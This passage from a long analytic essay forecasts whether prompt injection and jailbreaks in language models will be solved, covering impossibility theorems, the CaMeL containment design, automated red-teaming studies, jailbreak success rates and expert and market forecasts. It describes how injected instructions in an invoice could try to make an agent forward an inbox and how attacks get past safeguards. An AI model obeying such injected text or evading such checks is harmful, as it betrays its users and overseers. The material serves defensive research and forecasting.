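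Two theorems from 2026 are attempts to formalize the pessimistic view. Pant and colleagues prove that if a model uses the same embeddings for instructions and data, nothing inside it can guarantee that control over its behaviour depends only on a text's meaning, and not on quirks of its form. The proof excludes unusual weight settings for which no change to the text could affect who controls the model, but they argue that such a model would ignore its own users. They advise companies to treat prompt injection like buffer overflows and assume that it will happen. The comparison also gives some reason for hope, because memory-safe languages prevent buffer overflows by design.

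*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a wrapper, a program that rewrites a prompt before the model receives it, can't treat similar prompts similarly, leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every dangerous prompt safe all at once. Suppose a series of prompts gradually becomes more dangerous. A wrapper that leaves the safe ones unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly must also leave unchanged the prompt exactly at the threshold. If the danger rises steeply enough there, some prompts just past the threshold remain dangerous after rewriting. But refusing a prompt is a sudden change in treatment, so the theorem doesn't apply to wrappers that refuse. Most filters do refuse prompts, so the theorem rules out rather little.

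### What worst-case proofs leave open

No cipher with a short, reusable key is unbreakable in principle, because an attacker can always try every key. AES is secure in practice because trying 2^128 keys would take far more computation than anyone has. Similarly, a successful attack on a model might always exist but take too much computation to find, and Shafahi and colleagues list this among the ways to escape their theorems. For this to protect models, finding attacks would have to become much harder than it has been, since researchers have quickly defeated most published defences.

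Programmers can get around an impossible question by asking an easier one. No algorithm can decide for every C program whether it will ever misuse memory. The Rust compiler avoids the question by accepting only programs it can check, which means rejecting some harmless ones. Glukhov and colleagues suggest similarly restricting language models to a list of approved outputs. A bank's chatbot that can only choose among 500 prewritten answers will never explain how to make a bomb, but it also can't help with anything those answers don't cover.

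### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, which applies this idea to prompt injection with a smaller loss of usefulness. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's parts. Suppose a user writes, "Send my accountant the total from the latest Acme invoice."

1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which finds the latest email from Acme, extracts the total, looks up the accountant's address and sends the total there.
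2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Only the interpreter can use tools such as the inbox.
3. To extract the total, the interpreter passes the email to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter stores the value with a tag that records where it came from and what the program may do with it.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against policies that somebody wrote in advance. For example, a policy might forbid sending private data to an address that came from a stranger's email.

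If the invoice contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only return a strange "total". The planning model never reads the instruction. The first three steps follow a design Willison proposed in 2023, which protects the plan but not the values in it. If the plan took the recipient's address from an email, an attacker could still substitute another address, which the tags and policies are meant to catch.

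The guarantee is that outside text can't give the agent new steps or move data in ways that the policies forbid. An attacker can still falsify the data itself, for example by changing the total on the invoice, and can influence a summary that the user asks for. The guarantee also has small gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example of a program that reveals a secret by skipping a branch, because CaMeL doesn't tag anything on a branch that never runs. This is a covert channel like those in Lampson's confinement problem, and leaking one bit at a time is usually tolerable. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some features of Python make it hard to give strong guarantees about information flow.

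The loss of usefulness looks moderate for ordinary tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under prompt injection, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. But better planning won't help when the right plan depends on text that the planning model isn't allowed to read, as when a user asks an agent to deal with whatever is in an email. Somebody also has to write the policies, and strict ones will block some legitimate actions.

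CaMeL is a form of containment with an unusually strong guarantee. It is consistent with Pant and colleagues' theorem because ordinary software outside the model controls what the agent may do. Like other forms of containment, it doesn't help much against jailbreaks.

### A number for never

The probability assigned to "never" should therefore depend on what "solved" means. It should be well above half if the standard is a proof that no text can ever mislead a general-purpose language model. It should be close to zero for containment of narrow tasks, since CaMeL already provides much of that. The mature-software standard falls in between. The theorems barely apply to it, but agents that act on what they read may always be too easy to deceive. A prior of 20% is reasonable, but it is only a guess.

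The longer a problem stays unsolved, the higher the probability that it can never be solved, and this probability rises most for someone who expected a quick solution. Adversarial examples have been an open problem for 13 years. With a half-life of 10 years, a solvable problem has a 41% chance of staying open that long, and the probability that it can never be solved rises from 20% to 38%. With a half-life of 117 years, that probability rises only to 21%.

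| Prior never-share | Open 13 years, half-life 10 | Open 13 years, half-life 117 | Open 4 years, half-life 10 | Open 4 years, half-life 117 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| 20% | 38% | 21% | 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 71% | 52% | 57% | 51% |

The prior matters more than the record in most of the table. The prior should reflect what a well-informed person would have believed when the problem was new. Someone who chooses a prior of 50% because OpenAI and the National Cyber Security Centre are pessimistic, and then updates on the years of failure, counts those years twice, because they are part of the reason both organisations are pessimistic.

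A forecast can give a problem both a higher chance of never being solved and a higher chance of being solved soon. Starting from a 20% chance that adversarial examples will never be solved, someone who assumes a 10-year half-life now puts that chance at 38%, but still gives a 31% chance of a solution in the next decade. With a 117-year half-life, the chance of never solving the problem is only 21%, but the chance of solving it in the next decade is just 5%. Over the next century, the chances of a solution are 62% with the 10-year half-life and 35% with the 117-year one.

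More research would quickly make these two views' estimates diverge. Suppose AI systems soon do as much work on adversarial examples as people would have done in 50 years at the ordinary pace, and the problem is still open. The probability that it can never be solved would then rise from 21% to 27% with the 117-year half-life, and from 38% to 95% with the 10-year half-life.

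## Forecasts by experts, crowds and markets

A forecaster who can't decide between a half-life of 10 years and one of 117 could ask people who know the field. They may consider things that no formula uses, such as which research ideas look promising. Experts and crowds have done fairly well on questions about the next year or so that have a clear test and a trend to extend. They have done badly at predicting when breakthroughs will happen, and a general solution to prompt injection or jailbreaks would be a breakthrough. Few people have made numerical forecasts of such a solution, and those forecasts differ widely.

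### Forecasts of a secure model

Carlini's November 2024 survey included the question about an open-weight model that can withstand attack. About half of the questions asked for the probability of an event. The other half asked for a range of numbers that the respondent was 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini offered to email respondents every January from 2026 to 2030 to tell them how accurate their answers had been so far.

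Respondents were pessimistic about jailbreak resistance, and so far they have been right. Many also expected that AI would not prove a famous conjecture, but they turned out to be wrong within two years. Their 90% ranges were too narrow, since more than one answer in ten fell outside them, so they were probably also too sure of their other answers, including the pessimistic ones about jailbreaks. The respondents were volunteers, so they don't represent AI researchers as a whole.

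A play-money market on the same question was much more optimistic. The middle column below gives its prices in September 2025, from *[Carlini questions] Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, and the last column gives the hazard rate they imply for each year.

| Deadline | Market's chance | Implied chance for the year before the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | 22% | |
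| 1 January 2027 | 51% | 37% |
| 1 January 2028 | 57% | 12% |
| 1 January 2029 | 76% | 44% |
| 1 January 2030 | 83% | 29% |

Nobody has a reason to think a solution is more than three times as likely in 2028 as in 2027, so the jumps are probably noise. Only seven people had traded, and the market held 116 units of play money. The site was offering new users 1,000 units, so a single newcomer could have moved any of these prices a long way. So the 83% is weak evidence even of what forecasters believed, let alone of what will happen.

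The first deadline passed without a winner, which counts only slightly against a forecast of 22%. No model looks likely to meet the second deadline. When testers tried to break DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading open-weight model of 2026, even low-skill attacks got past its safeguards at least 98% of the time. A published jailbreak for the previous version worked on it without changes.

An earlier market drew more interest. In 2024 Davidad, a programme director at the UK research agency ARIA, publicly predicted that jailbreaks would be solved by the end of that year. He was persuaded by a new defence that interrupts a model's internal processing when the model starts to produce something harmful. Pressman (2024) set up a market on the prediction, *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle*, which would pay out if three respected experts declared jailbreaks solved in principle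 before the deadline. "Solved" meant reasonable certainty that a company could put a model with dangerous capabilities online without users gaining access to those capabilities.

For a while the defence looked promising. In September the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks reported that three models using it or related techniques were still unbroken in a contest with about 500 registrants. Another commenter replied that models of this family also refused harmless requests, such as how to grow roses. By mid-December the 95 traders gave the prediction a 4% chance, and the prediction turned out to be wrong.

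The traders' 4% doesn't show much skill, because only two weeks were left by then. The market is more useful as a warning about resolution criteria. One trader pointed out that Pressman and Davidad had both bet on yes, and that both were on the list of experts whose opinions would count towards the resolution. Pressman offered to sell his shares, and promised to write a full blog post defending his view if the result depended on it. A market on Carlini's question would have a similar problem, since whether "people generally agree" is also a matter of judgement.

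### Track records on short questions

Because there is so little evidence about the target itself, the next best evidence is how well similar groups have forecast other things. Five records follow, each with its sample, horizon and score.

| Forecast | Forecasters | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest on four AI benchmarks, 2021 | 60–70 | 11 months | 2 of 4 results inside the 90% ranges |
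| Survey of AI researchers, 2016 | 352 | About 6 years | Brier score 0.21 on 32 milestones |
| Metaculus tournament on AI, from 2019 | 25–100 per question | 6 months to over 6 years | Log score 0.70; site average 2.17 |
| Survey on AI in 2025 | 421 | About a year | Close on most benchmarks; Brier score 0.26 on three yes-or-no questions |
| Poll on P versus NP, 2002 | 79 who gave a date | Up to 17 years so far | 17 of 79 named a period that ended without a solution |

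The 2021 contest is the only one of the five that asked about robustness. Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley ran it on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate forecasts. Forecasters predicted the best published result on each benchmark for June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from mathematics contests) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
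| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robustness was the only benchmark on which progress was slower than forecast. The record passed the predicted 70.4% during 2023, about a year later than expected. The error was mild, because the actual result of 66.6% was within the forecasters' 90% range, while the results for MATH and MMLU were outside their ranges.

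The MATH forecast was far too low because of a single day. The model that scored 50.3% appeared on 30 June 2022, the date set for scoring. The day before, the record was still about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high. Extrapolating a trend can't predict a jump like that, and a solution to prompt injection would probably come as a jump too, if it comes at all.

Hypermind's forecasters won only about $20 per question on average, and its software didn't let them enter very wide ranges, but better-paid experts were surprised too, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the errors. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. By mid-2022, the real score had already reached roughly the 75th percentile of that prediction.

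Forecasts improved in the second year. *AI Forecasting* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares several groups' forecasts of AI performance on MATH and MMLU. The best were Steinhardt's own and those of Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions and gives more weight to users who have been right before. AI experts from a separate tournament ranked next, followed by "superforecasters", who have excellent records on general questions, and finally Hypermind. The middle of this ranking is tentative, because the tournament asked about 2024 and Steinhardt had to judge its forecasts before then. But knowledge of AI seems to have helped more than general forecasting skill.

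The 2016 survey covered a much longer period. Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a school essay. Levermore (2023) judged that AI had reached ten of them by February 2023, compared with the nine or so that the researchers had expected. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. They would have scored worse than 0.25 if they had all been 1.5 times later or sooner.

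So the researchers judged the overall pace well but were less good at telling the milestones apart. Giving all 32 milestones the same 28% chance, which also amounts to expecting nine to be met, would have scored 0.22. Levermore's method often rounds the researchers' probabilities down, which penalises them slightly. Even allowing for that, their knowledge of particular tasks, the only kind that helps in forecasting a single problem, added little to a good guess about the total.

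Metaculus forecasts about AI have had mixed results. Open Philanthropy (2023), a foundation that had commissioned a set of forecasts from the site, examined the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. On its scale, a forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero. The average score was 0.70, well below the site's usual 2.17, and about 30% of the forecasts scored below zero. Neither longer horizons nor fewer forecasters lowered the scores.

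Overconfidence was part of the problem. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 16 numerical questions and found that only two of the answers fell within the middle 50% of the forecast distribution, when eight should have. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would do this badly only about once in 500 times. Both of those answers were counts of papers published on some topic, which forecasters can mostly predict by extending a trend.

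The survey on AI in 2025 was most accurate where respondents had a recent trend to work from. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents were nearly as close on a test of machine-learning research, but on a set of cybersecurity tasks they expected 62%, and models finished the year at 82%. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) note in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that the survey stayed open until 20 January and that OpenAI announced its o3 model before it closed. o3 raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%, so later respondents had much less of the year's progress left to predict.

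The same people did worse on questions about risk and money. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for cyberattacks, 65% for autonomous behaviour, and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three levels rose, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. They also expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the companies reached $30 billion. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage reported much the same pattern. His Brier score was 0.22, and he did best on familiar subjects and where there were numbers to extrapolate.

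These records support using crowds to forecast AI security questions such as what the best model will score on Gray Swan's test next year. Forecasters have no comparable trend to extend in predicting when somebody will find a general fix.

### Dates for breakthroughs

The hardest mathematical item in the 2016 survey was proving new theorems good enough for the top journals. The median researcher gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2066 and a 10% chance by 2026. When Grace repeated the survey in 2022, the median date for a 50% chance was 2037. AI systems did this no later than 2026, proving theorems far more famous than the question required.

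A more recent panel was also surprised by AI's progress in mathematics. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys several hundred experts about AI. In August and September 2025, it asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The respondents included 277 experts and 58 superforecasters (LEAP, 2025). The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040 (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). At a constant hazard rate, this implies a chance of about 6% a year, or 7% for the first 14 months. AI systems solved two of the problems in roughly those 14 months.

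The two misses suggest that experts had no good way to predict the wave of 2026, even a year ahead. They don't prove that the experts were foolish, because an event with a 7% chance sometimes happens.

The polls on P versus NP go back further. William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled theorists on the problem three times, with 100, 152 and 124 respondents, according to Computational Complexity's *Third Poll on P vs NP and related Questions is out now!* (2019). In the first poll, 79 people gave a date for a solution (Gasarch, 2002). Five expected one by 2009 and another 12 in the 2010s, and all 17 were wrong.

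In the poll, 22% of respondents expected a solution by the end of 2019, which can be read as a 22% chance. The formulas used earlier for conjectures can also estimate this chance from the problem's age in 2002, which was 31 years.

| Forecast made in 2002 | Chance of a solution by end of 2019 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Gott's rule | 37% | 0.13 |
| Gasarch's respondents | 22% | 0.05 |
| Constant rate of 1% a year | 16% | 0.03 |
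| Half-life of 117 years | 10% | 0.01 |

One outcome isn't enough to determine which method is best, but the table shows that the theorists' forecasts didn't differ much from the base rates, despite their expertise.

Expertise did make them surer of the answer. *Guess Which Way?* (2024) reports that 61% of respondents believed P and NP are different in 2002, 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019, when the figure among experts was 99%. Growing agreement on the answer is evidently little help in predicting when someone will prove it. Likewise, growing agreement that prompt injection has no complete fix doesn't help predict when a partial one will arrive.

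Some theorists think predicted dates for resolving P vs NP are meaningless. Gasarch (2019), in *My Answers to My P vs NP Poll*, gave the year 2525. Aaronson, in *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, sided with the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that nobody can give decent probabilities for an event that depends on knowledge not yet created. Taken strictly, this would rule out any forecast for AI security. But forecasters can use a base rate without foreseeing the missing idea, just as an insurer needn't know which houses will burn down. Deutsch's argument therefore works better against confident dates from experts than against a rate estimated from many old problems.

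There is also direct evidence that many experts have no settled view. Grace's 2016 survey asked about human-level AI in two ways that were meant to be equivalent. According to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the median date was 2061 when the question was about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 when it was about automating every occupation. A 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Korzekwa and others found a similar gap, between 2047 and 2116. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one researchers had given a year before.

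Even a simple change in a question's format can change experts' forecasts. In 2016, researchers were asked when AI would have a 50% chance of writing a top-40 song, and their median answer was ten years. When asked for the chance that it would happen within ten years, they gave 27.5%. Anyone who surveys experts about prompt injection should ask in both formats and distrust the answers if they differ this much.

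Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of the problem, such as a few years if it seems easy, five to ten if it seems harder, and 50 if it seems very hard. If so, their predicted dates should move later as time passes. Over the six years between Grace's surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, half the shift expected if people always gave the same number of years. Forecasts for secure language models may shift in the same way, and experts' repeated answer of "about ten years" would then be no evidence that a solution is ten years away.

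### Late on capabilities, early on robustness

Steinhardt's contest suggested that forecasters underestimate how quickly AI will gain abilities and overestimate how quickly it will become robust. If this were generally true, a forecaster could correct for it by moving every expert's predicted date for AI security later.

There is decent evidence that people underestimate AI abilities. The contest's forecasts were too low on all three benchmarks that measured abilities. Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus users also underestimated progress on benchmarks, but overestimated growth in computing hardware and in the number of papers. The theorem and Millennium Prize forecasts predicted dates that were much too late. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster checked a set of January predictions mid-year and found that mathematics was well ahead of them, while logistics and video were about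 on track.

In 2023, no milestone in the 2022 survey could have been late yet, because the earliest median date was 2024. Alexander's popular finding from that year, that nine milestones had happened earlier than the researchers expected and none later, is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The other milestones were censored, like the problems still open in a Kaplan-Meier curve. The forecasts were still poor, because eight of the nine milestones came so early that the researchers had given them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. Some had already happened before the survey began, including a 2019 victory at poker that the researchers expected in 2027.

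Some forecasts have also overestimated progress. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checks the 2025 predictions in its own *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, and finds that the measurable quantities moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) later raised that figure to between 70% and 90%. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected a score of 88% on a test of programming tasks, but the best model scored 81%. Forecasts on Open Philanthropy's questions showed no overall bias in either direction. The direction of the error depends on who is forecasting and what they are asked.

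The evidence on robustness consists of two cases, the CIFAR-10 forecast and Davidad's prediction. If forecasters were equally likely to be early or late, both would be early a quarter of the time. Neither case is strong, because the CIFAR-10 result was within the expected range and Davidad's prediction attracted a market partly because it was so bold. The seven traders' 22% for January 2026 isn't a third case, because an event with a 22% chance usually doesn't happen.

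One plausible reason for such a bias is that a robustness score can drop whenever someone invents a better attack, whereas the questions in a mathematics test stay the same. A forecaster who extrapolates from reported robustness scores will therefore tend to be too optimistic. But robustness can also improve quickly. *AI in 2025*, a review, judged that models' own robustness was "not improving much" and credited the practical gains to separate models that screen inputs and outputs. OpenAI's 18-fold drop in successful indirect injections followed within a year. Nobody seems to have published a forecast of that figure beforehand, so it isn't evidence for or against the supposed rule, but someone who had applied the rule at the end of 2025 would probably have expected a smaller drop.

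Two cases and a plausible reason justify some caution about optimistic dates for AI security. They don't justify a correction of any particular size.

### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as good human forecasters on some kinds of question. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions taken from prediction markets and "dataset questions" generated from regularly updated data series. In 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, and it expected many to rank above them on dataset questions.

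Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison uses human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment employs superforecasters, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair. The AI systems have kept improving since that exercise, and the institute has to estimate statistically how people would have done on the newer questions.

AI ranks slightly lower when compared with people who are still forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of results from Metaculus, finds that AI systems beat the general public and come close to the site's combined forecast, but trail its best forecasters. On Prophet Arena, which uses questions from the prediction market Kalshi, most AI systems beat the average human trader but none beat the best, according to ML Safety Newsletter's *Prophet Arena*.

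The Metaculus review also found that capping forecasts distinguished the more successful systems from the rest. The caps prevented these systems from giving probabilities very close to 0% or 100%. This is an easy defence against the overconfidence in Carlini's survey, and it would apply equally to forecasts that prompt injection will certainly never be solved.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions that resolve quickly. A new system can appear on ForecastBench's preliminary ranking after about ten days, once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, and on the main ranking after 50 days. No AI system has a record on questions that take ten years to resolve, because none good enough has existed that long.

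AI forecasters will answer such questions anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* shows one system's reasoning about whether an initiative could halve the frequency of colds within 14 years. The system considered the budget, people's reluctance to use nasal sprays every day, the cost of cleaning the air in old buildings, and the lack of good data on how often people catch colds. It called the goal "an extraordinarily high bar", unless AI transformed the pace of research. The points are sensible, but that exception could outweigh all of them. It also applies to any long-range forecast about AI security, and AI forecasters have no more data than people do on whether AI will transform research.

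## Choosing comparisons and combining them into a forecast

No human or AI forecaster has a track record on ten-year questions about AI security, so a long-range forecast has to use data from other fields. Combining the records of conjectures, ciphers and software flaws gives about a 15% chance that some model will meet Carlini's criterion by the end of 2031, and 30% by the end of 2036. For a provable guarantee against prompt injection, the chances are 8% and 13% by the same dates. All four estimates depend heavily on judgement. For Carlini's criterion, the most important judgement is how much AI research will help defenders, given that it also helps attackers.

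### One problem in many classes

In 1866 the English logician John Venn pointed out that anything belongs to an indefinite number of classes. A 50-year-old man might smoke, run marathons and live in Leeds. Smokers, marathon runners and Leeds residents each have their own death rate, and he belongs to all three groups, so the statistics alone don't determine his chance of reaching 60. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

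Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. That fails for the man in Leeds if there are good figures for smokers and for marathon runners, but none for people who are both. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every serious account of probability faces some version of the problem, including those that treat a probability as a personal degree of belief. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that the problem gets easier for someone who makes many predictions at once, but that purely statistical tools can't solve it for an individual case.

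The forecast for prompt injection depends on which problems it is compared with. If it is treated as an open theoretical problem, it has about a 5% chance of being solved in five years. If it is treated as a mixing of commands and data, it resembles SQL injection, which had a remedy before anyone described the attack. OpenAI compared it to online scams, which nobody expects to end. Under Reichenbach's rule, we would use the class of attacks on machine-learning models, but none of the best-known problems in that class has been solved, so it gives no usable rate. Wider classes have more data, but the problems in them are less like prompt injection.

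### The case for using past cases

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a team, including Daniel Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. When the members wrote down how much longer they needed, their estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight more years, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

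The expert had known these facts but hadn't used them. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called the first kind of estimate the inside view, because it starts from the details of the project. The outside view ignores those details and starts from what happened to similar projects. In this case it gave both a time to completion and a share of projects that were never finished, and both were far more pessimistic than the team's plans.

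Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a three-step procedure: choose a class of past projects, find the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in it. He found that rail projects cost 45% more than forecast on average, and that cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Random errors would have averaged near zero, so the forecasters were biased, and more detailed planning had not removed the bias.

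This is good evidence for comparing railway projects with other railway projects. Flyvbjerg concedes that the right reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that the method can miss unprecedented outcomes. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) adds that choosing the class takes "both art and science", and that getting good data is the hardest part.

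In *Taboo "Outside View"*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel Kokotajlo objects to the term "outside view". He had noticed people, including himself, using it for trend extrapolation, deference to experts, gut feelings about what sounds weird, and much else. The evidence in favour of the outside view comes from real reference classes, and Kokotajlo thinks the other methods get an undeserved reputation from sharing the name. He recommends naming the specific method instead. A reference class needs a large sample of closely similar cases, whereas an analogy can work with fewer and less similar ones.

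By that standard, conjectures, ciphers and software flaws are analogies for AI security, even though the first two have fairly large samples. Kokotajlo also lists averaging several methods with weights chosen by intuition, which is how the forecast for Carlini's criterion works. He doesn't object to that as long as people don't present it as reference class forecasting.

### Five features

The analogies resemble the AI problem in different ways. In the table, "robust instruction-following" means a model obeys only legitimate instructions and stays within its developer's limits, even under attack.

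| Feature | Conjectures | Ciphers | Software flaws | Robust instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | Yes | Yes, a stated amount of work | Yes, for one class of flaw | No |
| Checkable answer | Yes | No, only failed attacks | Yes, for remedies like Rust's | No, only failed attacks |
| Active adversary | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changing target | No | Attackers' tools change | Programs and attacks change | Models, their uses and attacks all change |
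| Commercial pressure | Little | Moderate | Strong, but often weaker than cost | Very strong |

People agree on what a conjecture states, and a machine can often check the answer. The website Left to Solve offers 57,410 open problems to anyone's AI agents, including 1,939 written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. A solution counts if it passes a proof checker. But even in mathematics, a checker can't establish that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

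For language models, most of the difficulty comes from that gap, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Rando and colleagues point out that when another model judges the answers, a defence could use that same model to screen its own answers. The defence would then get a perfect score without being safe, because any harmful answer the judge missed would count as a failed attack.

Some researchers think jailbreaks are in one respect an easier problem than attacks on image classifiers, because a classifier has to understand a picture to answer "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat, while a chatbot only has to never explain how to build a bomb. Rando and colleagues reply that people can express the same knowledge in many ways, or request it in harmless-looking pieces. They suggest that scientists work on small, formal versions of the problem, as they did with images. That would give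 researchers a fixed problem to work on, though a solution to the small version might not carry over to the full one.

As with ciphers, the adversary makes any success temporary. The systems being defended also change. A model that only answered questions last year may read email and spend money this year, and each new capability gives adversaries something new to attack.

Commercial pressure is the main feature in AI's favour, and it has already had visible effects where companies chose to spend money. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that took testers about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. The speaker attributes the difference to dedicated investment. Governments add to the pressure. A report that Willison quoted during the dispute over Claude Fable 5 described making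 Anthropic's models impossible to jailbreak as one way out, but added that this might not be possible.

Conjectures match the AI problem on none of the five features. Their clear statements and permanent answers make them easier to settle, so the rate at which they are solved may be too high for AI security. But most conjectures have no money behind them, which suggests that the rate is too low. Ciphers and software flaws each match on at least two features, including the presence of an adversary, so both should get more weight than conjectures when forecasting Carlini's criterion. Conjectures should get more weight when forecasting a provable guarantee, because such a guarantee is a theorem.

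### Whether AI research will bring a solution nearer

AI systems settled about a third of the most-discussed open problems in mathematics in half a year. If they could do the same for AI security, the historical rates would be nearly irrelevant.

There are good reasons to expect AI to speed up progress somewhat. Developers have their strongest models before anyone else does, and can use them to attack a new model and repair it before release. The progress OpenAI reported in 2026 came partly from training against an automated attacker. AI systems could also design and test new architectures, which would probably be needed to create a boundary between instructions and data.

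But more automated work doesn't always mean more security. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment with two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both attacked the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith found 7,132 successful injections and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three attacks not used in training. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection obeyed the attacker in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other. The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups tested.

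According to the researchers, this happens because an attacker that finds a working trick keeps rewording it. Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacker for finding new techniques and trains the target model to check each action against the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average on a standard test, and one of the hardened models completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. But attackers that rewrote their injections for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. Forty tasks and small models are thin evidence, but they suggest that a hundred times as much automated testing may yield much less than a hundred times as much security.

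A mathematician's AI also knows when it has finished, because a checker accepts the proof. A defender's AI can only report that it found no attack. And the attackers have AI too. The cipher record gives a way to see how the two effects combine. About 70% of the submissions to NIST's competition survived their first 13 months. Suppose that credible defences for language models would do equally well over a year, and that AI multiplies both the supply of defences and the amount of attack by k. Then the number of defences that survive a year changes by a factor of

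k × S(k) / S(1)

where S(k) is the share that would survive k years' worth of attack at the old pace.

The change in the number of survivors depends on S. If each unit of attack is equally likely to succeed, S(k) = 0.7^k. Doubling both sides yields 1.4 times as many survivors, a fivefold increase yields 1.2 times as many, and a tenfold increase yields only 0.4 times as many. In that case, faster research on both sides eventually reduces the number of lasting defences. But NIST's surviving submissions became much harder to break after the first year, and 52% remained unbroken after more than five years. If AI defences followed that pattern, a fivefold increase on both sides would yield 3.7 times as many survivors.

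AI defences have so far looked more like the first case, since researchers broke 32 of the 34 they set out to test. A net factor of 2 is a reasonable guess for Carlini's criterion. AI should help more with guarantees, because attackers no longer matter once a guarantee is proved. But the factor of 130 measured in mathematics looks far too high, because AI security researchers, unlike mathematicians, don't start with a precise statement. A factor of 10 for guarantees is also a guess.

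### A forecast for Carlini's criterion

The forecast starts in December 2026. "Out for a while" means a year here, so a model must be released by the end of 2030 to count by the end of 2031. That leaves four years of research for the five-year forecast and nine for the ten-year one. Retraining the weights doesn't count as a jailbreak.

For the never-share, 20% is the guess made earlier for the mature-software standard, and four years without a solution hardly change it.

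This forecast uses a rate of 1% a year for conjectures, the higher of the two published estimates, because the lists probably omit many problems that people solved quickly.

The cipher record shows how often designs fail but not how often good ones appear, so the second rate has to be a judgement. Suppose a credible defence for a leading open-weight model has a 5% chance of appearing each year. Nobody has produced one in 17 combined years of work on adversarial examples and prompt injection, and a 5% rate would give that result 43% of the time. Multiplying 5% by the 70% of designs that survive a year gives a 3.5% chance each year that a defence appears and goes on to survive a year.

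For software, the relevant event is major programs coming to pass Carlini's test, not the invention of Rust, because Chrome passes the test even though memory flaws remain common in it. The Morris worm showed in 1988 how badly networked software could fail, and by 2024 Carlini considered several major programs reliable. One success in at most 36 years gives a rate of at least 2.8% a year. A single case chosen because it succeeded is poor evidence, but this one matches the wording of the question most closely.

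| | Rate per year | Weight | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjectures | 1.0% | 20% | 4% | 9% |
| Ciphers | 3.5% | 40% | 13% | 27% |
| Software flaws | 2.8% | 40% | 11% | 22% |
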